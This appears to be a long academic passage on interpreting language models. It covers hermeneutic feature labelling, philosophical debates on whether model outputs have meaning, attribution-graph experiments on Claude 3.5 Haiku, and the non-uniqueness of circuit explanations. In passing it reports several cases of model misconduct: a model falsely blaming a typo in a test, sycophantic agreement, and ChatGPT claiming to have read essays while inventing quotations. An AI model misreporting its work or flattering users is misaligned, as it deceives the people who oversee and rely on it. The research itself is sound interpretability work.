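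Vaesen and van Amerongen also deny that people *should* reason as Dennett describes. Someone with a new DVD player can find the play button without the manual, because the button has a triangle or the word "play" on it. They treat the mark as a message from a rational designer.

León and Lawler reply that Dennett never meant to describe everything people do. He picks out the part of ordinary practice that works well and recommends it. That people also consult intentions would count against him only if those intentions were central and irreplaceable, which León and Lawler think the critics have not shown. They also suggest that the DVD player's designer can be hypothetical. Some literary theorists hold that a text means what we can attribute to an imagined author, whatever the real author had in mind. Similarly, a user can ask what a sensible designer would have meant by the triangle.

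This reply also answers the charge that Dennett contradicts himself by recommending reverse engineering, which reconstructs the engineers' reasons, while calling those reasons irrelevant, because an assumption can be useful without being true. The reply works less well for the play button. A hypothetical designer has to know that a triangle means "play", and we know this only because actual manufacturers adopted the convention. Facts about real makers therefore seem to be needed, at least as evidence. Dennett can allow this, since he thinks Martians would misjudge the chip in an old electronic typewriter unless they knew some economic history. The chip was a complete computer because putting one in was cheaper than designing something simpler.

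León and Lawler concede more about the jars. They suggest that Dennett could say the jars were batteries in some sense, although their owners didn't know it, but they admit that separating function so far from what anyone did may be a weakness. Lawler and Parente (2013) had made a similar point in *Otra vuelta de tuerca sobre Dennett y la hermenéutica artefactual*, complaining that Dennett ascribes functions too freely and loses the standards that come with them. For example, a toaster that burns every slice is defective only if its function is to toast. If its function is whatever it now does best, such as holding a door open, it might not count as defective at all.

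The play button comparison applies to the parts of a system that developers design and name, such as a coding model's tools. It applies less to learned features, since no designer marked them for anyone to read. The jars are a closer comparison for these features. If a probe can predict a failed test from a model's activity, that activity *could* serve as a record of failures, just as the jars could have served as batteries. Researchers can intervene on the activity to test whether the model uses it that way, much as chemical analysis can test how the jars were used. They also need to take care with words such as "error", because a feature that doesn't respond to an obligation has missed something only if its function is to detect obligations.

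### From "legal language" to "obligation"

Interpretation can be combined with testing. Suppose researchers find a feature in a language model and look at the twenty passages that activate it most strongly. All twenty come from contracts, so they label the feature "legal language". They then test the label on 200 new passages, half of them legal. The feature activates on 40 of the 100 legal passages and 30 of the 100 others.

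This result counts against the label. The feature does not fire on 60 of the 100 legal passages, and even the difference between 40 and 30 may be due to chance. If the feature fired equally often on both kinds of text, samples of this size would still differ by ten or more about one time in six. Dennett's reasoning also counts against the label, because the feature would be a very poor detector of legal language.

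The researchers then read the 70 passages on which the feature fired and notice that all of them state an obligation. One of the non-legal passages might be a note telling a babysitter that the children have to be in bed by eight. The researchers change the label to "obligation". Such a feature would plausibly be useful, because a text that states an obligation often goes on to say when it is due or what happens to someone who ignores it. This is only weak support for the label, though, since people can find plausible labels even for features of untrained networks.

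All 70 passages that activated the feature state obligations, but the strength of this evidence depends on the 130 passages that did not activate it. If nearly all of those also state obligations, the result is little evidence for the new label. If 70 of them do, the feature activates on only half of the passages in the sample that state obligations. The researchers derived the label from the 70 passages that activated the feature, so they can't also use those passages to test it. They need new material, preferably of a very different kind, so they turn to recipes and the rules of games.

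If the label is right, the feature should fire on "A player who draws a red card must miss a turn" and not on "This soup comes from Genoa." "Simmer for ten minutes" is less clear, because it is a command but a cook who ignores it wrongs nobody. The researchers have to decide whether it counts as an obligation before they look at what the feature does. Otherwise, they could make either result fit the label.

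Suppose the feature fires on the game rules but not on the recipes. This fits both "obligation" in a narrow sense and "the word *must* or *shall*". To separate the two interpretations with specific evidence, in Føllesdal's sense, the researchers can test the feature on "It must be raining", which uses "must" but expresses no obligation, and on "The dishes are your job tonight", which expresses an obligation without using either word.

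Several of these steps are interpretive. The researchers had to see what the first twenty passages had in common, judge that each of the 70 stated an obligation, and decide what to say about simmering. They also went through a hermeneutic circle, since they got the label from the passages and the label then changed how they read the passages. They first read "The tenant shall pay the rent on the first of each month" as typical legal prose, but under the new label they read it as a duty that happens to be in legal wording.

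Drawing new passages, deriving predictions, recording where the feature fires and counting the results are ordinary hypothesis-testing. But the counts rely on interpretation, because someone has to judge each of the 70 passages before reporting 70 out of 70. Researchers who like their label may see obligations where there are none. Having several people classify the passages without knowing where the feature fired would guard against this. Their classifications would still be interpretations, but comparing them would show how far people agree.

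Scientists sometimes postpone interpretation. Nordmann and Bylieva (2025), in *Hermeneutic Dimensions of Science and Technology*, describe an eighteenth-century dispute over whether electricity consists of one fluid or two. Georg Christoph Lichtenberg proposed the neutral terms E+ and E−, which could refer to two fluids or to a surplus and a lack of one. Both sides could use them, and research went on without settling the question. Similarly, researchers can number a model's features and report when feature 4127 fires without agreeing on what it means. But a number does not help them decide what to try next, whereas the label "obligation" gave the researchers a reason to look at the rules of games.

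Nordmann and Bylieva also discuss the physicist Heinrich Hertz, who compared rival interpretations of Maxwell's equations and then discovered radio waves. Hertz thought his experiments had fixed the physical meaning of the equations, and noted with some regret that people soon offered rival interpretations of his discovery. Similarly, if the feature passes all its tests, its researchers can expect somebody to propose "requirement" or "norm" instead of "obligation". They will then have to find passages that fit one label but not the other.

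### Interpreting the model

Several recent writers on AI explicitly appeal to hermeneutics. Demichelis (2024), in *The Hermeneutic Turn of AI*, uses a castle to illustrate Dilthey's distinction. We can explain which materials and techniques went into the castle, but we have to interpret historical evidence to understand why its builders put it where and when they did. Demichelis thinks AI brings science closer to the humanities, because nobody can determine exactly why a neural network produces a given result. Techniques that measure the importance of each input give only estimates, so in his view we can only "interpret" how the network works.

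That argument is too hasty. A thermometer gives only an estimate, but reading one isn't much like reading a poem. As Erasmus and colleagues argued, the weights allow an exact deduction of any output, although the deduction doesn't help anyone understand it. Interpretation is necessary because someone has to decide which patterns in the network matter and what to call them, and this would be true even if every measurement were perfect.

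Demichelis is more convincing about history. He quotes the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who argues that even when an algorithm produces nonsense, the nonsense tends to follow the structure of historical prejudices. A test can show that a model treats two groups differently, but someone has to choose which groups to compare, and that takes some knowledge of who has suffered discrimination and how. History can also explain why the model treats one group worse than the other. Testing alone would not have supplied these hypotheses, although it can check many of them.

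In *Interpretative Interfaces*, Benabdallah (2026) wants people without technical training to interpret the inside of a model for themselves. Benabdallah argues that explanations tend to end the user's inquiry, because the system presents its account as authoritative and the user accepts it. Benabdallah compares the alternative to the margins of medieval manuscripts, where readers wrote comments and translations. A user would pick a token (a word or part of a word) and follow it through the model's layers, watching its position on a two-dimensional map shift as the model processes the context. They could attach notes along the way, which would build up into what Benabdallah calls a "glossed model".

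This could give more people a chance to notice things, and it would leave a record of how they read the model, which a table of test results does not. But there is no evidence yet that it improves anyone's understanding. The current prototype inspects GPT-2, a small, older model with twelve layers, and the workshops with users have not yet taken place. The map can also mislead, because it reduces hundreds of dimensions to two, so two tokens can look close together when they are far apart in the model. Benabdallah knows that every way of displaying the layers is already an interpretation, and plans to offer many of them. That should help users treat what they see with caution, but they would need tests like those for "obligation" to find out whether a note is true. Benabdallah emphasizes manipulation, but the core action of following and annotating a token is closer to careful observation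 than to intervention, because it doesn't change the model's activity.

Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Computational hermeneutics*, make the bolder claim that generative models themselves interpret, though not in the way humans do. They describe these models as "context machines", which determine what should come next from what is already there. Their main example is self-attention, the operation most current language models use to combine information from different parts of a text. In each successive layer, the network computes how relevant other tokens are to a given token and mixes in information from them accordingly. Kommers and colleagues see this as an instance of the hermeneutic circle, with the tokens as the parts and the text as the whole.

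The comparison gives researchers something to look for, but mutual adjustment is not enough for interpretation. A weather simulation also updates each region of air in light of its neighbours, and nobody thinks it is interpreting anything. Most chat models process each token using only the text up to that point, so the numbers computed for an early word don't change when the text ends surprisingly. A human reader can reread the beginning with the ending in mind. A model might still do something similar when it processes later tokens, but researchers would have to show this with experiments on its internals.

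### Interpreting with the model

Kommers and colleagues are more convincing about evaluation. Most benchmarks assume that each task has a right answer, which is reasonable for adding up an invoice but less so for writing a condolence letter or a song. They identify three difficulties with such cultural tasks: meaning depends on context, different communities can have different valid interpretations, and ambiguity is often part of what makes a work good. They therefore want evaluations to run over several exchanges, include the people who use the system, and measure the cultural context as well as the output.

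The examples they give are themselves tests. One study found that models' "relationship building" with users appeared only after several turns of conversation, so a single-prompt test would have missed it. A benchmark compares the social norms that Chinese and American viewers apply to AI-generated videos. In these cases, hermeneutics complements testing by helping people decide what to test and whose judgement should count as the standard, which they cannot learn from a benchmark score.

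Lawyers, teachers and scholars already use language models to help interpret texts. Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, worries that these users will take a fluent answer for the settled meaning of a text, without asking which sources and values it depends on or what other readings are possible. He proposes treating every output as a candidate reading that people must check, contest and take responsibility for. He reserves the word "understanding" for human interpreters who stand in a historical tradition, but this is mostly a decision about terminology. Demichelis offers more of an argument, claiming that understanding involves a feeling of things falling into place and that machines cannot have this feeling. But people often have that feeling about readings that turn out to be wrong, so it can't be what makes a reading right.

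Razeghi's main proposal is the Hermeneutic Safety Loop, a procedure for decisions that are important or hard to reverse. People and the system first produce several interpretations of the situation. They write down the values and assumptions behind each one, compare the interpretations with the supporting evidence, choose one, and record the remaining disagreements. A named person then authorises the decision. Suppose a court uses a model to summarise a judgment. A test could show that every sentence is accurate even though the summary leaves out the dissenting opinion. Whether the dissent should be included depends on what the summary is for, and someone has to be accountable for that choice.

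He also lists ways this kind of collaboration can go wrong. Users may check less and less as they get used to fluent answers, or an institution may present its own value choices as the neutral output of a machine. A system may also produce long explanations that give users no way to challenge the result, which he calls false transparency. These dangers are plausible, but the paper is conceptual and reports no trial of the procedure. People could fill in every step of the record and still accept whatever the model suggested first. One way to test whether the loop makes them more careful would be to plant mistakes in the model's readings and count how many of them people catch with and without the loop.

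## Does the text a model writes mean anything?

Razeghi's procedure treats a model's output as a candidate reading that people should check, which assumes that the output has a meaning. Some philosophers deny this. In the invoice case, the model wrote that the test contained a typo, which raises three questions. Does that sentence have its ordinary English meaning when a model produces it? Did the model mean anything by it, as a programmer making an excuse would? Can a reader properly find a meaning in it and learn something? The answers can differ. For example, a sentence in a phrase book has a meaning in its language, although nobody is using it to tell anyone anything.

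### The argument that it means nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that the text a language model writes has no literal meaning. They claim that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Her listeners can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and will assume she means that, which would make her right. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people will still judge that she said something false, because she meant the animal. Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," "she" and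 "her" could each refer to either woman, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think only the speaker's intention can settle which.

They then generalise. Any string of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and even within English, "boot" can mean part of a car in Britain but not in Canada. So something has to connect a speaker to one set of conventions. It is enough that Sita's thought about the animal causes her to say the sentence. They call this an implicit intention, and it doesn't require a conscious plan.

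They support the second premise by looking at how models work. A model splits text into tokens, and "bat" gets the same number whether it means the animal or the piece of equipment. Training adjusts the model to predict the next token, so they argue that if it intends anything, it intends to predict tokens. The same kind of network can also process proteins or brain scans, and they see no way for it to register that its numbers stand for words.

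### Does literal meaning need an intention?

In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) present the dispute as three claims that can't all be true: chatbot output is meaningful, meaningful output requires communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject the third, and regard ChatGPT as a full linguistic agent. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, because they think it is false even of people.

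Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may say "rats" by accident. In a quiz they would lose the point, because "rats" still means rats, even though they never intended to say it, and the sentence is false. Similarly, suppose a doctor wants to remind a child about a school test at 4 pm but sends the message to a nurse by mistake. A nurse who then tests a patient at 4 pm has misunderstood the doctor but hasn't misread the message.

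Stone and Stojnić explain these cases by how people produce words. In standard psychological models, a concept activates several related entries in a mental dictionary, and the most active entry determines what the speaker says. On Stone and Stojnić's account, that entry also determines which word the speaker has uttered, and the word's meaning depends on the entry's history, back through other speakers to the word's coining. "Racket" for sports goes back to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while "racket" for a noise began as an imitation of the sound, so they are two words. In Sita's case, the entry for the animal was the most active, so she said something false, and the account doesn't need to appeal to her intention to explain why.

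These cases are strong evidence that a sentence can mean something its speaker didn't intend, but weaker evidence that a system with no intentions could produce a meaningful sentence, because the quiz contestant and the doctor both intended to speak English. Stone and Stojnić extend their account to models by comparing them with a chess program. The program doesn't intend to follow the rules of chess, but we count its outputs as moves because its designers built it to calculate in accordance with those rules. The comparison works well for words whose meaning depends only on convention.

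Pronouns are harder. Stone and Stojnić discuss the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People hear it as a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her". It still sounds wrong after the speaker explains that "her" meant Thatcher, which it shouldn't if the speaker's intentions fixed the reference. Stone and Stojnić conclude that linguistic rules tie the pronoun to the matching position in the previous clause. But "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him" can mean that Liz retaliated against Phil or that she joined in against Stanley. On their view, the sentence has two possible underlying structures, each of which fixes who "him" is. Something must still determine which structure a given utterance has, and they say little about what that would be in a model. So for some sentences there may be no fact about what a model's pronoun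 refers to, but that wouldn't make "Madrid is the capital of Spain" meaningless.

### Do models lack the intentions?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case for their second premise relies too heavily on the first step of processing. An ambiguous word such as "bat" enters the network as the same numbers every time, but self-attention then mixes in information from the surrounding words. "Racket" near "tennis" therefore soon has a different internal pattern from "racket" near "din". Stone and Stojnić cite experiments in which models separate word senses in this way.

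Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the later patterns are also open to many interpretations, but so are patterns of firing in Sita's brain. By their own account, an implicit belief consists of internal units that correspond to things and vary with the properties of those things. Whether a trained model contains such units is an empirical question, and how the model splits up its input doesn't answer it. They also stress that a model picks its next token partly at random, but this can't be what makes the output meaningless, since a developer can turn the randomness off.

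Stone and Stojnić have a better reason to doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions. Post-training scores texts, and nothing guarantees that the scores track any particular message. Suppose a user asks which of two answers is right and adds, "I think it's P." A flattering system might reply "Yes, it's P" when P is right and "Yes, it's Q" when Q is right. It favours the word "yes" whatever the word conveys. A communicative intention in the full sense, which goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, requires even more, because the speaker must aim to change the listener's mind by getting the listener to recognise that aim. It is hard to say what in a score for text would correspond to this. These points make the second premise plausible, and stronger than the first, but they don't prove it, since a network may develop structure that nobody trained it for.

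### Can a model inherit meaning from a community?

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) use externalism to answer the sceptics. Externalism is the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Suppose Lucy reads on a website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Gödel proved it, so Lucy's only belief about Peano is false. She still refers to Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. A model's training text also consists of words that people have used to refer to things, and Mandelkern and Linzen think this history may be enough for the model's words to refer too.

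Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with a condition from Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, that a person who borrows a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition. Lucy meets it because she formed a concept of Peano from the website and that concept drives her use of the name. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that borrowing might require an intention, but only a very slight one, and they see no clear argument that models can't have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that models can't have even slight intentions, for the reasons they gave before, so their answer depends on their second premise.

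They also raise a problem about shared names. Millions of people are called Muhammad. If a model has one vector for the name, and a famous boxer is its main source, then a message telling a customer called Muhammad his credit score would refer to the boxer. This would be a serious problem if the model treated every occurrence alike, but context again changes the internal pattern. Stone and Stojnić would add that the aardvark's name is a new word with the same spelling, and that it has its own history from then on.

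*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) objects that the appeal to history makes reference look too thin, as if it were only a line from the output through the training data to a human use and then to an object. This seems right. A program that drew single letters at random from the same books would have a history leading back to the same authors, but it would produce words only by luck. The history has to pass through a mechanism that distinguishes words and combines them sensibly.

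Another reply relies on some theories that a word's meaning is its role in reasoning, so it doesn't need to appeal to the outside world. On these theories, a model would mean *and* by "and" if it inferred "A" and "B" from "A and B", and "A and B" from the two together. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical switch can follow the same pattern with high and low voltages. "And" joins claims only if what is on either side of it is a claim. They deny that a model's sentences are claims, so this objection also depends on their main argument.

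### Libraries and printing presses

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe how a mechanism could pass meaning on. They build on the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that language models are cultural technologies like libraries and printing presses. Their version, *bibliotechnism*, adds that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word has *basic* meaning, which only an agent can produce. On a photocopy of the page, the word has *derivative* meaning. It still refers to the poet, even if the page blew into the machine by accident.

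But models write sentences that nobody has written before. To explain how these could have derivative meaning, Lederman and Mahowald start with simpler programs. One picks words at random from its texts. Each word keeps its meaning because it is copied, but if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole means nothing, because the words came together by chance. Another program takes an existing sentence and swaps in a different name, giving "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is new and false, but it means something because the program has preserved the original sentence's structure.

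For language models, they propose that the preserved property is *intelligibility*, meaning that someone could understand the string by the conventions of the language. Grammaticality would be too weak, since some grammatical sentences are nonsense. Their rough test is that a model trained on intelligible text reliably produces intelligible text, while one trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish. If so, the model's words inherit their meanings from the training text, and its sentences inherit the "glue" that binds words together.

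Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with an imaginary language, English*, which has the same sentences as English but with very different meanings. A model trained on the writings of English* speakers would plausibly learn the same weights as one trained on English, and write the same text. They conclude that models are sensitive to statistics rather than to intelligibility. But a photocopier used by English* speakers would also print the same marks as ours, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies normally keep the meaning of the original. Each copy means whatever the local original means, so this test can't show that models fail to pass meaning on. The relevant difference is that a model, unlike a photocopier, rearranges the text. It is fair to ask how much a text can be rearranged before it loses its meaning, and Lederman and Mahowald give only a rough answer.

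### Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for bibliotechnism. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them, and give true facts without revealing who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, served on the Committee of Public Safety, grew paranoid, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. They take this to be Robespierre. If nobody in the training text had called him Marion Starlight, the name can't have inherited its reference from that text. They call this the *novel reference problem*. A stronger example would be a model drawing a new picture in keyboard characters and naming its parts, which they expected models to be able to do.

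They look for other human intentions that might supply the reference:

- **The people who rate outputs in training.** Models that never had such feedback can probably coin names too.
- **The developers.** One team might build a model to chat and another build the same model to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first team's model could name anything.
- **The user.** A random program could produce the same prompt by chance, and Lederman and Mahowald think the answer would still refer to Robespierre. A sceptic about model meaning need not agree.
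- **The reader.** They find this the most promising option, but it seems to let in too much. If a frog's croak sounded like "rain" and came only on nights before rain, listeners could learn about the weather from it, but the frog wouldn't be speaking English.

Stone and Stojnić deny that coining a name requires an intention. Suppose a friend playing the same game wants to describe the politician Paul Barras, but misremembers the history and gives the facts about Robespierre. Stone and Stojnić say the text is still about Robespierre. This is less convincing than their quiz example, because one could equally say that the friend named Barras and described him incorrectly, just as Lucy was wrong about Peano.

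The name "Marion Starlight" also may not refer to just one person. Much of the description fits Louis de Saint-Just, who served on the same committee as Robespierre and was guillotined with him. Researchers could restart the conversation from the end of the description many times and ask who was being described. If the answer were always Robespierre, something in the text or the model would have determined whom the name referred to, but if the answer varied, perhaps nothing had.

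On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for something. Anyone who thinks models have intentions can apply this theory to them directly, so Lederman and Mahowald count coined names as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. This step depends on interpretationism. For an interpretationist, a model intends the name "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre if attributing that intention predicts well enough how it will answer further questions about Marion Starlight, and if such explanations work for enough of its other behaviour.

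Someone who thinks an intention has to be a particular kind of inner state can accept the same transcript but might instead conclude that names don't need intentions, or that this one refers to nobody. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with the second option, on which a model's ordinary sentences have derivative meaning and only its coined names fail to refer. So in an earlier version of the paper, they addressed the argument to readers who have at least some confidence in interpretationism.

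### Reading without an author

Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye are fairly permissive on the third question, whether a reader can properly find meaning in the text. If an ant's trail happened to spell a sentence, we could read it by pretending a competent speaker had written it. They call the result *ersatz meaning* and think it explains how people learn from chatbots. When a model answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence about bats, readers take "bats" to mean the animal because that reading is relevant and likely to teach them something.

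Stone and Stojnić object that we need real meaning to say what is wrong with a chatbot's output. When the writer Amanda Guinzburg sent ChatGPT links to her essays, it assured her that it was reading every word, then quoted lines that weren't in them. To call what it wrote false, they argue, we have to take it to mean what it seems to mean. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye can call it false using the meaning readers pretend it has, so this argument doesn't refute them. The dispute changes little for someone checking a model's claims, who either way reads the sentence as English and compares it with the facts.

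This kind of reading doesn't require anything inside the model that resembles an author's intention, so it reveals little about what is inside. Stone and Stojnić imagine the same dialogue coming from hidden human workers, a program that joins retrieved passages, and a neural network, and hold that the sentences mean the same in all three cases. A developer who opens the invoice test and finds no typo knows that the model's report was false, but can't tell from the meaning of the sentence whether the model was making an excuse.

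## What does a mechanistic explanation show, and is it the only one that fits?

To find out what led the model to report a typo, researchers can study the steps inside the network. They usually look for a circuit, a part of the network that produces a particular behaviour, and then work out what each piece does. Experiments can show that the pieces have the effects the researchers claim, but it is harder to show that no other account of the pieces would pass the same experiments.

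### How researchers find a circuit

To explain a model's behaviour mechanistically, researchers propose which parts and connections produce it, intervene on those parts, and compare the effects with the proposal's predictions. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

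In one example, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training text. Both routes lead to "Austin", so we can't tell from the output which one the model took.

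To propose the parts, the researchers needed units they could label. Single neurons are poor candidates because many respond to several unrelated things, so they trained a *replacement model*, which approximates the activity of the original model's neurons using 30 million features, few of which are active at once. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them. For the Dallas prompt, they computed how strongly each active feature promoted the others, removed the features that contributed little, and grouped the rest by hand.

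The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influence which. In this one, "Dallas" features promoted "Texas" features, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote the answer "Austin".

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers first fixed their feature labels and groups, then intervened on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" features, "say a capital" weakened and "Texas" barely changed. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

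They also ran the model on the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found features for California. When they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

This swap is better evidence than the suppressions. Suppressing a feature can show that the answer depends on it, but this is weaker evidence of what the feature contributes, because many kinds of damage can spoil an answer. If the model goes through the state, swapping the state should produce one particular new answer, which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would give no reason to expect. The swap is therefore specific evidence, in Føllesdal's sense, for a step through the state. It doesn't rule out a shortcut operating at the same time, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses both. So "it worked out the state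 first" is true of the model but only partly explains the answer.

The method can also show that its users' expectations were wrong. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". The researchers expected the model to choose the rhyme when it reached the end of that line. Instead, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green", this affected the final word only if they did it at the line break.

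### How far the Dallas experiments reach

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The replacement model also leaves gaps, which appear in the graphs as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. Because it copies the original's attention patterns, a graph does not explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. The Dallas case shows that a two-step mechanism exists in one model on one kind of prompt, but not how common such mechanisms are.

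Some of the agreement between the graphs and the experiments is automatic. When the researchers suppress a feature, they hold the network's activity at the altered values up to a chosen layer, so any effects on features before that layer must match the direct effects in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, which is another reason to treat the output "Sacramento" as better evidence than a weakened "Texas" feature.

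The stronger an intervention is, the less its result reveals about what the model does without interference, as with the oversized doses in the cheating experiments. Some of the swaps used features for places that are not US states, and these needed a stronger intervention to change the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features fit less naturally into the circuit. A further question is whether the "Texas" feature is *about* Texas or merely helps to produce the name of its capital.

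### Does a network contain its own explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the Explanatory View Hypothesis, that neural networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand. They argue that a network that answers correctly on new inputs has picked up regularities in its training data. Regularities allow a shorter description, as when an equation and a starting position replace a table of a pendulum's position at each moment. As a network learns to generalise, structure forms inside it. They call the ideal account of the network's behaviour in terms of that structure its *ur-explanation*, and a researcher's explanation is good to the extent that it matches this account.

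This lets them distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily faithful* if its intermediate steps also match the network's activity, layer by layer. The explanation "multiply the number by itself" is only behaviourally faithful to the toy model that looks up squares in a table.

They count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four conditions:

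- **Model-level.** It explains the network and not the larger system that uses it. In the invoice case, it would explain why the network made the edit command likely, but not how the surrounding software carried the command out.
- **Ontic.** It refers to things that really exist. "The aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes a chain of causes, but there is no aether.
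- **Causal-mechanistic.** It follows the causes from start to finish without gaps. "All metals expand when heated" cites a law. An account of how heated atoms vibrate harder and move apart gives the mechanism.
- **Falsifiable.** Some possible result would count against it.

The Dallas explanation clearly meets the first and last of these, but it has a gap at every error node. One can also question whether its features are real, since they come from the replacement model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the reality of features by adapting the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. This argument has some force in the Dallas case, because it would be odd for "California" to produce "Sacramento" if the label had nothing to do with how the model works. But the argument gives no reason to prefer one of two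 incompatible explanations that succeed equally well.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the ur-explanation is unique, but they also think the best explanation depends on the interpreter's existing concepts and goals. Someone who wants to steer a model can manage with a less detailed account than someone who has to guarantee that it is safe. The two claims are consistent because a model with one ur-explanation can still have many useful explanations, just as one city can have many useful maps.

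A harder problem is that several algorithms may meet the definition of explanatory faithfulness for the same network. The steps of an algorithm have values such as "true" or "Texas", but a network's activity consists of long lists of numbers. Before anyone can check whether the two match, they have to decide which numbers count as which values. If several choices work equally well, each may make a different algorithm faithful.

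Under the hypothesis, people can also *understand* what they extract. This depends on a conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call Explanatory Optimism. The weaker form of the conjecture is that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of such a system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for it, and they accept that the search for mechanistic explanations would face serious difficulty if networks relied mostly on concepts that no human could grasp.

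### Two ways to compute exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is a logical function that is true when exactly one of A and B is true. More than one algorithm can compute it. The *not-both* algorithm checks whether at least one of A and B is true and whether they are not both true, and returns true if both checks pass. The *one-without-the-other* algorithm checks whether A is true without B and whether B is true without A, and returns true if either check passes. In the table, 1 means true and 0 means false.

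| A | B | A or B | Not both | *Not-both* result | A without B | B without A | *One-without-the-other* result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The results agree in every row, so no choice of inputs can tell the algorithms apart, but an intervention can. Suppose an engineer builds each algorithm from labelled parts and runs it once with both inputs false and once with both true. Every run gives 0. In the *not-both* machine, the engineer then copies the value of "A or B" from the both-true run into the both-false run. "A or B" is now 1 and "not both" is still 1, so the result changes to 1. In the *one-without-the-other* machine, both intermediate values are 0 in both runs, so copying them between runs can't change the result.

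A trained network has no labelled parts, so to run this test researchers have to decide which neurons to swap and how much activity counts as "true". They can decide this differently for each algorithm.

### Counting the explanations that pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation of a network meets the usual criteria. They call this uniqueness *identifiability*, after the statistical term for a model whose parameters the data can fix uniquely. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or, because a network that small can be searched exhaustively.

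One strategy was to find circuits first and interpret them afterwards. The researchers tried every way of deleting neurons and connections, and found 85 circuits that still computed exclusive-or perfectly. They then looked for interpretations of each circuit that fitted its neurons' activity, treating the neurons as logic gates, which compute simple functions such as "and" or "or". They found 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

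The other strategy was to start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. The researchers took the *not-both* and *one-without-the-other* algorithms and searched for neurons that could stand for their intermediate values. They tested each candidate with swaps like the engineer's, copying a value from one run into another in both the algorithm and the network. The share of swaps after which the algorithm and network gave the same output is called interchange intervention accuracy. Both algorithms achieved a perfect score in the same network, with a total of 159 different assignments of neurons.

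In a wider set of trained networks, as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect assignment.

The problem is real, but these counts exaggerate the number of serious rivals. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit in another exclusive-or network. In some of them, a neuron receives one signal that means "not both inputs are true" and another that means "neither input is true". One reading has the neuron switch on whenever the "not both" signal is off, and another has it switch on only when both signals are off. These readings disagree only when "not both" is off and "neither" is on, which no input can produce because both inputs would have to be true and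 false at once. An intervention could force this combination and show which reading is right, but the circuit-first strategy doesn't require one.

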